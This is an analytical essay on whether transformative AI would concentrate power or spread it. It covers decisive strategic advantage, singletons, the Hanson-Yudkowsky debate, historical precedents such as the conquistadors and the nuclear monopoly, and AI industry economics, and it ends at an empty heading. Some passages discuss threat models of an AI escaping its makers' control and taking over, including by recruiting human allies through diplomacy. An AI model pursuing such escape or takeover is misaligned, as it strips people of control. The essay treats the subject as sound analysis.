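# Will Transformative AI Concentrate Power or Spread It? Winner-Take-All and Broadly Shared Outcomes

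## What would count as one actor winning, and what would count as sharing?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some people who expect it think one company, government or person could gain power over everyone else, because whoever first built the strongest systems could use them to stay ahead. Others expect rivals to copy the technology, prices to fall, and the gains to eventually reach most of the world. A winner-take-all outcome is one in which a single actor gains either lasting power over all others or nearly all the income. A broadly shared outcome is one in which many independent actors keep real power and most people become materially better off. Many possible futures fit neither definition, such as one in which ten enormous companies own everything and everyone else is poor.

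Much of the disagreement is about speed. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and guesses about its length run from weeks to decades. The short guesses usually rest on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up progress by improving AI. The term comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky retells Good's argument that a machine smarter than its makers would also be better than they are at designing machines, so it would build a smarter one, which would build a smarter one still. A head start matters more in a fast takeoff. A six-month lead matters little if six months of work yields a slightly better product, but a great deal if it takes AI from human level to something no human can match. Whether progress would accelerate like that, and whether the leader would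 pull further ahead of its rivals while it did, is a separate technical dispute.

### Having the advantage and using it

The usual term for a winning lead is "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a level of technological and other advantages that would enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that weapons that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction. A state with a nuclear arsenal, for example, can wreck its enemies without being able to govern them.

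The definition doesn't require the holder to use the advantage. Yudkowsky insisted in 2008 that a mind more powerful than any other might still leave people alone, depending on what it wanted. If someone does take charge, the result is what Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine (an AI far beyond the best human minds). Bostrom even allows for a moral code that nearly everyone follows and enforces on everyone else.

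So a singleton need not be a winner-take-all outcome. If the citizens of a world republic could vote its government out, they would still share power. But an agency able to block every internal threat to its supremacy might also be able to block an election, so a democratic singleton counts as sharing only if its rulers cannot change the rules that let citizens remove them. Bostrom points out that when an ordinary state goes bad, its neighbours can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers, whereas a bad singleton would have no neighbours to do any of this.

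### Access, power and income

Who has access to the technology, who holds power and who receives the income are separate questions, and people often answer one with evidence about another. Access means being able to use the best AI, or to build it. Power is an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist, a workable definition that Stead and Hobbs adapt from the sociologist Max Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Income covers wages, profits, rents and whatever governments or companies hand out.

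Suppose that one company runs the only AI worth having. It earns 60 of every 100 dollars that the world economy produces, and pays out 55 of them in equal shares to everybody alive. The company monopolizes the technology, yet most of the world's income is shared equally. The income figures don't show who can stop the payments. People have an enforceable claim to the money if courts and legislatures can make the company keep paying, but if the board can stop whenever it likes, it has power over everyone who lives on the payments.

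Suppose instead that forty companies compete to sell equally good AI, which anyone can rent for barely more than it costs to run. The developers make little profit. But the AI does almost every job better and more cheaply than a person could, so wages dwindle and the income goes to the owners of what the AI runs on, such as chips, power stations and land. If one person in a thousand owns those things, that small group keeps nearly all the income, even though the AI market is highly competitive. Stead and Hobbs describe a related case, in which a single developer makes its AI widely available but still captures almost all of the economic benefit because of the structure of the market.

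Power can also be concentrated while the other two are widely shared. Every citizen of a country could have a superb AI assistant and a comfortable income while the army and the police run on AI systems that obey only the president. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, takes seriously the possibility that most people might live better than today's richest do, for as long as the powerful allow it, but have no say in anything that matters.

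In the past these things have been loosely linked, because rulers and employers needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. People who could withhold their labour could bargain for both money and votes. Stead and Hobbs and 80,000 Hours all worry that automation would take away that bargaining power, which is the main reason to keep the three questions separate. Finding that a dozen developers have models of nearly equal quality would be good evidence about access, but weak evidence about income and almost no evidence about who commands the army.

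### Possible winners

The winner could be an AI system that escapes its makers' control. It could also be a person who controls the AI systems (such as a head of state or chief executive), a company, a country, or a coalition of countries.

The human candidates for a single winner are nested within one another. A company operates in a country that has courts, tax collectors and soldiers, and Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the 2008 debate, thought an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would very probably nationalise a firm on the verge of such a breakthrough. A country, in turn, contains groups with conflicting aims. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that a state could win a race for AI and then fail to remain stable at home. If the United States came to dominate the world and kept holding contested elections,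 its voters would share a power that billions of foreigners had lost, but if a faction then seized the government, a handful of people would have all of it. Saying that a country has won therefore leaves out who holds power within it. Coalitions are even less unified. Amadori and colleagues report that some strategists hope a bloc of democracies will get ahead and stay ahead, but its members would have to agree on who runs the systems and could later fall out.

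The concern here is with human winners, and mostly with AI that does what its controllers intend. That is a large assumption, and according to Amadori and colleagues, it divides two camps that otherwise agree about how fast and how far AI will advance. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" think the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" think nobody will be able to control it, so no human will win the race. A more sceptical camp, the "replacement doctrine", expects AI to take over much human work without giving anyone the means to defeat everyone else. Human and machine winners can also be hard to separate. 80,000 Hours expects many scenarios to involve some of both, and a dictator who governs through AI advisers that no human can check would be hard to classify.

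### How concentrated is the world now?

Income and power are already distributed very unequally, but nobody is close to having all of either. As a baseline, 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%.

At market exchange rates, no country earns much more than a quarter of the world's income. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses projections by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts American output at more than $31.8 trillion out of a world total of $123.6 trillion, or 25.7%. In the same IMF data, StatisticsTimes (2026) finds the United States $11.2 trillion ahead of China, which leaves China with about 17%. China's economy is the larger of the two after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, but market exchange rates suit a question about buying chips and influence abroad.

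For companies, 80,000 Hours divided Walmart's revenue of $680 billion by a world GDP of $110 trillion and got about 0.6%. Amazon has since overtaken Walmart, with annual revenue of $716.9 billion to Walmart's $713.2 billion, according to the business magazine Fortune. World output has grown too, to $118.2 trillion in 2025 according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), so the largest company's share is still about 0.6%. Even this overstates the company's share of the world economy, because GDP counts only the value that each producer adds, whereas a retailer's revenue includes what it paid its suppliers. The 500 largest companies in the world took in $43.1 trillion in 2025, more than a third of world GDP, but their profits were $3.39 trillion, less than 3% of it (Fortune, 2026). Their contribution to GDP lies somewhere in between, since it also includes the wages they pay.

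If everyone else's income stayed the same, the American economy would have to grow to nearly three times its size to match the rest of the world combined, and Amazon's revenue would have to grow more than 160-fold. On income alone, a country starts far closer to dominance than any company does. But companies may have shorter routes to power, since turning an army against its government doesn't require half of world GDP.

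80,000 Hours estimates that around half of world GDP, some $50 trillion a year, currently pays for human labour, which makes wages the main way most people get income. It also reports that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Political power is no more evenly distributed. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, while almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections.

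### How the question arose

The current form of the argument began in late 2008 with a long exchange of blog posts between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team gave the public its first look at a computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart meant all of it to help the team build better tools, but he lost most of his funding within a few years. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. On that view,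 AI would come from many projects that trade with and copy one another, and no single project would dominate the world.

Yudkowsky thought one project would probably pull far ahead of the others. At a later debate he described the scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement," in which a small team finds a few deep insights, builds an AI that can reprogram itself, and leaves everyone else far behind. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and he understood Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%.

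They also disagreed about how much the outcome depends on the competitors' choices. Hanson warned that people can turn any big technology into a total war just by expecting one, since anyone who believes the other side will take everything has reason to stop sharing. Yudkowsky replied that it depends on how abruptly progress comes. If progress is smooth, nobody takes everything, even if nobody shares. If it is somewhat steeper, a project that hoards its discoveries will pull ahead as its gains compound, while sharing prevents this, and only in this case can expectations be self-fulfilling. If progress comes in sudden large jumps, one more discovery puts the world within a single project's reach, however much everyone has shared until then. Yudkowsky thought AI belonged in this last category. Hanson answered that anyone who thinks AI is far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology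 needs a very good argument, and that he had not yet heard one.

The two debated again in 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), the vote went from 45–40 in Yudkowsky's favour to 33–32 in Hanson's, with 20 fewer people voting the second time.

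Bostrom wrote in 2005 that Earth would more likely than not end up with a singleton eventually, and his 2014 book brought the question to many more readers. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one session of an online reading group on the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become ten thousand times as productive and still account for only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional.

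In most of these arguments, the winner was the AI itself, but in 2025 more attention shifted to the people who control it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on more than whether AI shares human aims, and treats a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger in its own right. The 80,000 Hours profile ranks extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems but counts only a few dozen people working on the AI-driven kind. Stead and Hobbs (2026) set three conditions for an extreme case: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Under the third condition, a lead that rivals erase within a few years would not count as winning.

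This change of subject weakens Hanson's best argument, that something tiny would have to outgrow everything else on Earth. A government or a leading AI company is not tiny to begin with. A commenter on the Jane Street debate pointed out in 2011 that nation-states start with a large share of the world's research resources and are better at keeping secrets. Hanson's other challenge applies to any supposed winner. Farming and industry also gave some people an enormous head start, and anyone who expects a different outcome from AI has to explain why.

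## Did earlier technological leads concentrate power, and did it last?

Technological leads have sometimes given a few people power over many others, occasionally for centuries. In other cases, rivals caught up within a few years, or the leader never managed to turn its advantage into control. The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s, Britain's Industrial Revolution, the American nuclear monopoly and Standard Oil differ in how large the lead was, what its holders did with it and what ended it.

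### The conquistadors

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later held Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 men, captured the emperor that November and occupied the Inca capital a year later. In the Indian Ocean, Afonso de Albuquerque seized Hormuz, Goa and Malacca for Portugal between 1507 and 1515, which gave him a hold on some of the richest trade in the world.

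In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that these conquests refute a common assumption about takeovers. Christiano and others had argued that an actor must become stronger than the rest of the world combined before it can take over, so it has to start big or outgrow everyone. Kokotajlo replies that the conquistadors did neither. They had steel, horses and gunpowder, but their enemies could still kill a man in armour, and gunpowder was in short supply. The Portuguese had an even smaller advantage over their opponents. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home. He thinks experience made the difference. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had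 spent a century advancing around Africa. The invaders knew which promises they could break and how useful a captured emperor would be, while the people they attacked had never dealt with anything like them.

Critics of the essay, drawing on writers such as Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, replied that Old World diseases were the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the new emperor within months. A few years before Pizarro arrived, an epidemic, probably also smallpox, killed the Inca emperor and set off a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reported that his overall view had not changed. He argues that disease cannot have cut these empires' strength by more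 than about 90%, which would still leave the invaders vastly outnumbered, and that it did not help Albuquerque in Asia. The 90% limit is doubtful, because an empire that loses its ruler and half its officers in one season may lose far more than half its strength if the survivors no longer know whose orders to follow.

Local allies are a bigger problem for the claim that a tiny force beat an empire. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. About 99% of the attackers were therefore native. Many were from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and took the whole region. Kokotajlo thinks the alliance supports his case, since an AI with human followers might also win by diplomacy. That's fair, but Cortés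 still needed a divided opponent and a great many people willing to join him.

The same equipment achieved much less where those were missing. Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them eventually reached Mexico. In southern Chile the Mapuche, who had no emperor to capture, killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for another three centuries. These are substantial failures, and they count against Kokotajlo's argument that he did not cherry-pick, which rests on there being no long lists of failed attempts. Albuquerque's success was also narrower than the other two, because his ships and guns won him ports but he never ruled much beyond them.

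Spain held Mexico until 1821 and most of Peru until 1824. Its military advantage had faded long before, since anyone can learn to ride and shoot. Spanish rule outlived that advantage partly because the conquerors took over existing empires and kept their systems of tribute and forced labour. That rule ended when the colonists broke away, after Napoleon's invasion of Spain in 1808 left them without a legitimate king. The conquistadors kept much less than the Crown did. The Crown took the government of Mexico away from Cortés, and rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541. Portugal lost Hormuz in 1622 and Malacca in 1641, to enemies with European ships as good as its own.

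### Britain and the Great Divergence

Britain's industrial lead built up slowly. In *British Economic Growth and Development*, Stephen Broadberry estimates that output per head grew 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, a rate he calls not particularly fast. Britain pulled ahead mainly because its economy seldom shrank. Historians use the term Great Divergence for the gap that opened between the industrialising countries and everyone else.

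Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) states that Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and uses this figure to suggest how far AI might raise the American share. However, a footnote gives the dates as 1500 and 1900, so the period begins more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution. The standard long-run estimates, in Angus Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), show how the earlier start date affects the figure.

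| Share of world GDP (%) | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1973 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| United States | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 22.1 | 21.4 |
| Germany | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Japan | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| China | 24.9 | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.8 | 4.6 | 12.3 |
| India | 24.4 | 24.4 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

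Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1870, but it only tripled between 1700 and 1870, a period that includes the whole Industrial Revolution. Much of the eightfold rise came from faster population growth. Britain's share of the world's people grew from 0.9% to 2.5%, so its output per head rose about threefold relative to the world average. Maddison warns that the figures from before 1820 are more conjectural. Kenneth Pomeranz, whose book popularised the term "Great Divergence", thinks Asia was richer than Maddison estimates. If Pomeranz is right, Britain's early share was smaller than the table shows and its rise was steeper.

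Britain's lead was much greater in manufacturing alone. In Macmillan's textbook table *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, Britain's share of world manufacturing rises from 1.9% in 1750 to 22.9% in 1880, while China's falls from 32.8% to 12.5%. A country can evidently dominate the leading industry of its time while producing less than a tenth of the world's total output.

But Britain's power far exceeded its share of income. By 1913 it ruled nearly a quarter of the world's people. Steam gunboats helped it defeat China in the First Opium War of 1839–42, but its hold on India began before industrialisation could have made much difference. In 1757 the East India Company, a private trading firm with its own army, won control of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey, largely because the opposing army's commander had secretly agreed to change sides. The company governed through Indian officials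 and fought with Indian troops, who by 1857 outnumbered its European soldiers by more than five to one. It probably came closer than any other company in history to conquering a large country, but after many of its Indian troops rebelled in 1857, the British state abolished its rule and took over India.

Britain tried to keep its technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843, but neither rule worked well. Samuel Slater, who had learned as an apprentice how Britain's cotton-spinning machines worked, sailed for America in 1789 and helped set up a successful mill in Rhode Island. By 1870, according to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, American industry already produced 50% more per worker than British industry, and by the First World War it produced twice as much. Germany overtook Britain in industrial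 output too, with 17.7% of world industrial production in 1913 compared with Britain's 14.0%, according to figures published by Fordham University. Copying explains only part of this. Broadberry thinks the overtaking owed a lot to Germany and the United States moving workers out of farming later than Britain had.

Countries outside this group took far longer to catch up. Japan began to industrialise in earnest after 1868, but its share of world output only rose sharply between 1950 and 1973, when its economy grew by more than 9% a year. China's share was still below 5% in 1973. Both grew quickly by adopting technologies that others had already developed, which, as Forethought points out, is much easier than inventing them. On Maddison's figures, western Europe and its settler offshoots (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) produced 25% of world output in 1820 and 57% in 1950,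 and still produced 45% in 2001 with 12% of the population. Britain lost its lead within a century, but the first countries to industrialise stayed far richer than the rest for much longer.

The US Council of Economic Advisers has made the same comparison. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI will cause a second divergence, after 25 years in which many poorer countries grew faster than the richest ones. The evidence is mixed. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China. But seven countries had models among the best 200, and Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, trailed the frontier by only 11 months. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, while low-income countries, many of them short of electricity, accounted for less than 1%. These figures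 suggest that the old pattern could return, with countries that already have power grids and trained workers catching up with the leader while the poorest fall further behind.

The paper is a weaker guide to transformative AI. It mostly leaves aside systems that could do everything a human can, because those would bring explosive growth and a very different world. It also comes from the staff of a president who has promised to win the AI race, and it treats American dominance as a goal. In April, the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated that goal and the comparison with the Industrial Revolution.

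### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. This was probably the largest purely military lead any state has had over its main rival. Yet during those four years the Soviet Union tightened its grip on eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin.

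For most of this time the Americans had very few bombs. The Department of Energy (1993) lists 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until the government released its own numbers, outsiders could only estimate, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* from NRDC, an American environmental group, has higher numbers for every year, but still only 32 for 1947. In early 1947 the military probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Hardly anyone knew this. The Federation's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reports a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law on atomic energy, complained that the public could not tell whether the country had five bombs or five hundred.

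Even a larger arsenal might not have won a war. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into western Europe. The United States would have needed millions of soldiers to rule the Soviet Union, but it had sent millions home since 1945.

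The government's restraint also mattered, though it's hard to separate from weakness. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war while it still could. President Truman never did. When Stalin blockaded Berlin in 1948, Truman supplied the city by air and sent bombers to Britain, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. The Past's *The ultimate arms race* describes a government that felt no particular need for a large stockpile and had no clear strategy for using the one it had. At home, the army failed to keep control of the technology. Alex Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013) recounts how scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, became a formidable lobby and, with McMahon's help, turned Congress and Truman against the army's bill. The law passed in 1946 put atomic energy under a civilian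 commission.

That June, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed before inspections began. Neither side trusted the other enough to disarm or open up first. The Soviet Union also had a reason to wait, because it was already working on its own bomb. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year.

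Soviet espionage shortened the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was close to a copy. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. By common estimates, the monopoly might have lasted a year or two longer without espionage. The American stockpile was growing fast by then, from 170 bombs in 1949 to 299 in 1950 and 438 in 1951, so a longer monopoly would have tested American restraint more seriously. It's therefore risky to conclude from 1945–49 that a leader with a monopoly on the strongest weapon won't use it to dominate. For most of that period the United States couldn't have done so, and the monopoly ended about when domination was becoming more realistic.

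Even so, the technology has not spread far. Eight decades after Hiroshima, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because the countries that already had them worked to keep others out.

### Standard Oil

Standard Oil dominated American oil refining but never governed anyone. When John D. Rockefeller incorporated it in Ohio in 1870, it refined at most about a tenth of the country's oil. In early 1872 it bought 22 of its 26 competitors in Cleveland in less than two months, and by about 1880 it had roughly 90% of American refining. Its share was still above 80% in the late 1890s, then fell to around 70% by 1906 and 64% by 1911.

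Several advantages, rather than a single invention, explain Standard Oil's rise. Large refineries had lower costs, and because Standard could promise huge, regular shipments, the railways gave it secret discounts that smaller refiners couldn't get. It used the profits to buy rivals and build pipelines. Consumers also gained, because kerosene became much cheaper over these decades.

Competitors had already taken about a quarter of Standard Oil's market share by May 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered its division into 34 companies, the ruling usually credited with bringing it down. An oil strike at Spindletop in 1901 started a boom that gave rise to Gulf and Texaco in Texas, where antitrust law made it hard for Standard to operate. Abroad, the company faced Russian oil and what became Royal Dutch Shell. The law had also been slow. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, and Ohio's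 supreme court ruled against the company in 1892, but Standard reorganised in New Jersey and carried on for nearly two more decades.

Breaking up Standard Oil dispersed control of the industry without redistributing Rockefeller's money. He held shares in all the successor companies, and as their prices rose he became richer than ever. The government could break up the company only because it did not depend on it for revenue, courts or soldiers. Standard Oil had money and many political allies, but it could not stop the Supreme Court's order from being enforced.

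### Reasoning from a few famous cases

Four cases are far too few to yield a probability, and these four are famous because something dramatic happened. A fair sample would include all the large technological leads that came to nothing, such as Engelbart's, and technologies like the telephone that spread around the world without giving anyone dominance over it. The cases are also not independent, because Britain's empire grew out of an ocean trade that Portugal and Spain had opened up. The choice of dates matters too. The same table supports an eightfold or a threefold rise for Britain, depending on the starting point, and the nuclear monopoly can look like evidence of restraint or of incapacity, depending on which of its four years one considers.

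The speed of catch-up in these cases is particularly hard to apply to AI. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb, and other countries took most of a century to match British industry. Those times depended on how fast people could learn, build factories and train successors, and on how quickly the leader was advancing. If AI sped up the leader's work much more than its rivals' copying, the rivals might never catch up.

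In all four cases, the winner also needed many people. Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans, the East India Company needed Indian soldiers and clerks, Truman needed physicists and aircrews, and Rockefeller needed thousands of refinery and pipeline workers. These people could refuse, rebel or take what they knew elsewhere. Slater carried Britain's spinning technology to America, and Fuchs passed the bomb design to Moscow. A rebellion by Indian soldiers ended the East India Company's rule, and Spain's own colonists ended its rule on the American mainland. A leader whose AI could fight, administer and do research would have few of these weak points. But the AI itself would be easier to steal than anything in these examples. Even with the bomb design, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and make its own plutonium, while someone who copied a trained model would have the finished product and need only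 the chips to run it.

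## Is the AI industry tending toward monopoly?

A developer spends billions of dollars on a leading AI model before anyone uses it, but very little on each answer the model gives. This cost structure favours large producers, as it did in oil refining. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains why an industry that was fiercely competitive at the time might end up with only one or two sellers. Other forces have so far kept several rivals close behind the leaders.

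### Falling costs per user

Pre-training, which turns a vast body of text into a general-purpose model, is the largest single cost of building the model, and that cost is the same whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular job, costs much less. Running the model costs a little each time someone uses it.

OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much size matters. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the industry. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute (computing capacity) in 2025. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half to serve around a billion users. That suggests a yearly fixed cost of $8 billion plus $8 per user, leaving out salaries and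 other expenses. OpenAI has committed to spending about three times as much on compute in 2026, so the last column of the table triples the fixed cost.

| Users | Average cost per user, $8 billion fixed cost | Average cost per user, $24 billion fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $808 | $2,408 |
| 100 million | $88 | $248 |
| 500 million | $24 | $56 |
| 1 billion | $16 | $32 |

Economists call this increasing returns, which means that doubling all inputs more than doubles output. With the lower fixed cost, a developer spends $8.8 billion to serve 100 million users. Spending twice as much would let it serve 1.2 billion, twelve times as many. A newcomer with 10 million users would have to charge $808 per user to break even, while the largest company could charge $16.

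But the advantage of size shrinks as companies grow. Two developers with 500 million users each would have costs of $24 per user, only $8 more than a monopolist serving everybody. If the fixed cost tripled, that gap would grow from $8 to $24 per user, so each more expensive generation increases a single producer's cost advantage.

The same model can also check code, plan holidays and give health advice, so its developer can spread the cost of training over many industries. Korinek and Vipra expect these economies of scope to be very large. A company that sells only legal AI has to recover the whole cost of its model from lawyers, unless it rents or downloads someone else's.

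### Data, talent and suppliers

Users produce data that developers can train on, so a popular model might improve faster and become more popular still. Korinek and Vipra think this feedback matters but is not the main source of model quality. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the lagging firm if extra data soon stops helping much. Exclusive data is probably a stronger advantage. Google has YouTube, and xAI has the posts on X. By 2024, 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's web crawlers. Developers can replace some of this data with synthetic data generated by AI systems, but that takes compute, which large companies also have more of.

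Good researchers want to work where the chips and other good researchers are, so a newcomer often has to pay them extra to leave a market leader. That raises the cost of entry, although these hires bring some of the leader's knowledge with them.

Vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, could give large firms a further advantage. Google designs chips, rents out data centres, trains models and builds them into Gmail. Such a company could deny its rivals chips or customers. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and a developer of competing models, could use its position to strangle OpenAI. But Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has since signed up Google and Amazon as well. Anthropic has agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus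 2. So far, suppliers have preferred the income to shutting out a rival. Many suppliers are also investors. Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia own stakes in OpenAI, so the industry has fewer independent companies than a list of developers suggests.

### Could one company capture the market?

A market tips when one company's lead attracts so many customers that its rivals can't recover. Korinek and Vipra write that many online platform markets went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before a shake-out left one or a few survivors earning monopoly profits. Investors had funded all the competitors, each hoping to back the survivor. Fierce competition today is therefore weak evidence that a market will stay competitive.

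AI lacks one of the main reasons platform markets come to be dominated by one company. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but nobody gains much from other people's use of ChatGPT. Habit keeps some users with one service, and a flat monthly fee discourages them from paying for a second. But businesses that buy models through a marketplace can switch fairly easily. Switching may become harder as assistants build up years of a person's history and gain access to their accounts.

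OpenAI's early lead in generative AI did not turn into a monopoly. At the end of 2023, GPT-4 had a clear technical lead, and 69% of spending on generative AI went to products from OpenAI and from Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models. A year later, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. When users compared answers from the two top-ranked models, they preferred the leader's only about 55% of the time. xAI, one of the top four companies, was less than two years old.

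OpenAI also cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months. Korinek and Vipra describe the industry as close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price covers only the cost of serving one more customer. In the example above, that price is $8, and no developer recovers any of its $8 billion fixed cost. Low prices help customers, but a long price war could drive out every developer without rich backers.

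Rising training costs both help and hurt the leader. They keep out newcomers, but the leader also has to pay them again for each new generation of models, so its past investment gives it little protection. How many developers can afford to keep paying depends on how fast the market grows. Suppose a billion customers each pay $40 a year and cost $8 to serve. That leaves $32 billion for fixed costs, enough for four developers that spend $8 billion each, but for only one that spends $24 billion. If better models persuaded the same customers to pay $104, and serving them still cost $8, there would be $96 billion for fixed costs, enough for four developers that spend $24 billion each.

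Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or expected profits would rise faster. Since then, revenue has grown extremely quickly, at least for the leaders. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts it above $65 billion by August. Google and Meta can also pay for training with advertising profits. A smaller developer with neither source of money is in a much worse position.

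### Superstar firms

Economists have debated for years whether a few large firms are taking over the wider economy. Akimitsu (2026) summarises the main findings in *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper on the AI supply chain. David Autor and colleagues (2020) found that most American sectors had become more concentrated since the early 1980s. They argued that business had moved to a few highly profitable "superstar" firms, which helped explain why workers' share of income was falling. Jan De Loecker and colleagues (2020) estimated that the average markup, the amount by which a price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit, rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in the 2010s. Most of the increase came from the firms with the highest markups.

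However, C. Lanier Benkard and colleagues (2026) found that concentration in the median market fell between 1994 and 2019 when they defined markets narrowly, as antitrust authorities do, to include only products that customers can substitute for one another. Both results can be true because when a large company enters many small markets, the sector as a whole becomes more concentrated while customers in each market gain another seller. Similarly, Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues (2021) found that concentration rose nationally but fell locally, as would happen if national chains opened branches in towns that had only one shop.

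AI could follow the same pattern. Google might gain a larger share of the industry's total revenue while adding competition in coding tools, video generation and medical advice. The narrow markets matter more for prices, but a company's total size may matter more for political power, because it can spend money from one market to gain influence anywhere.

### Who has the compute?

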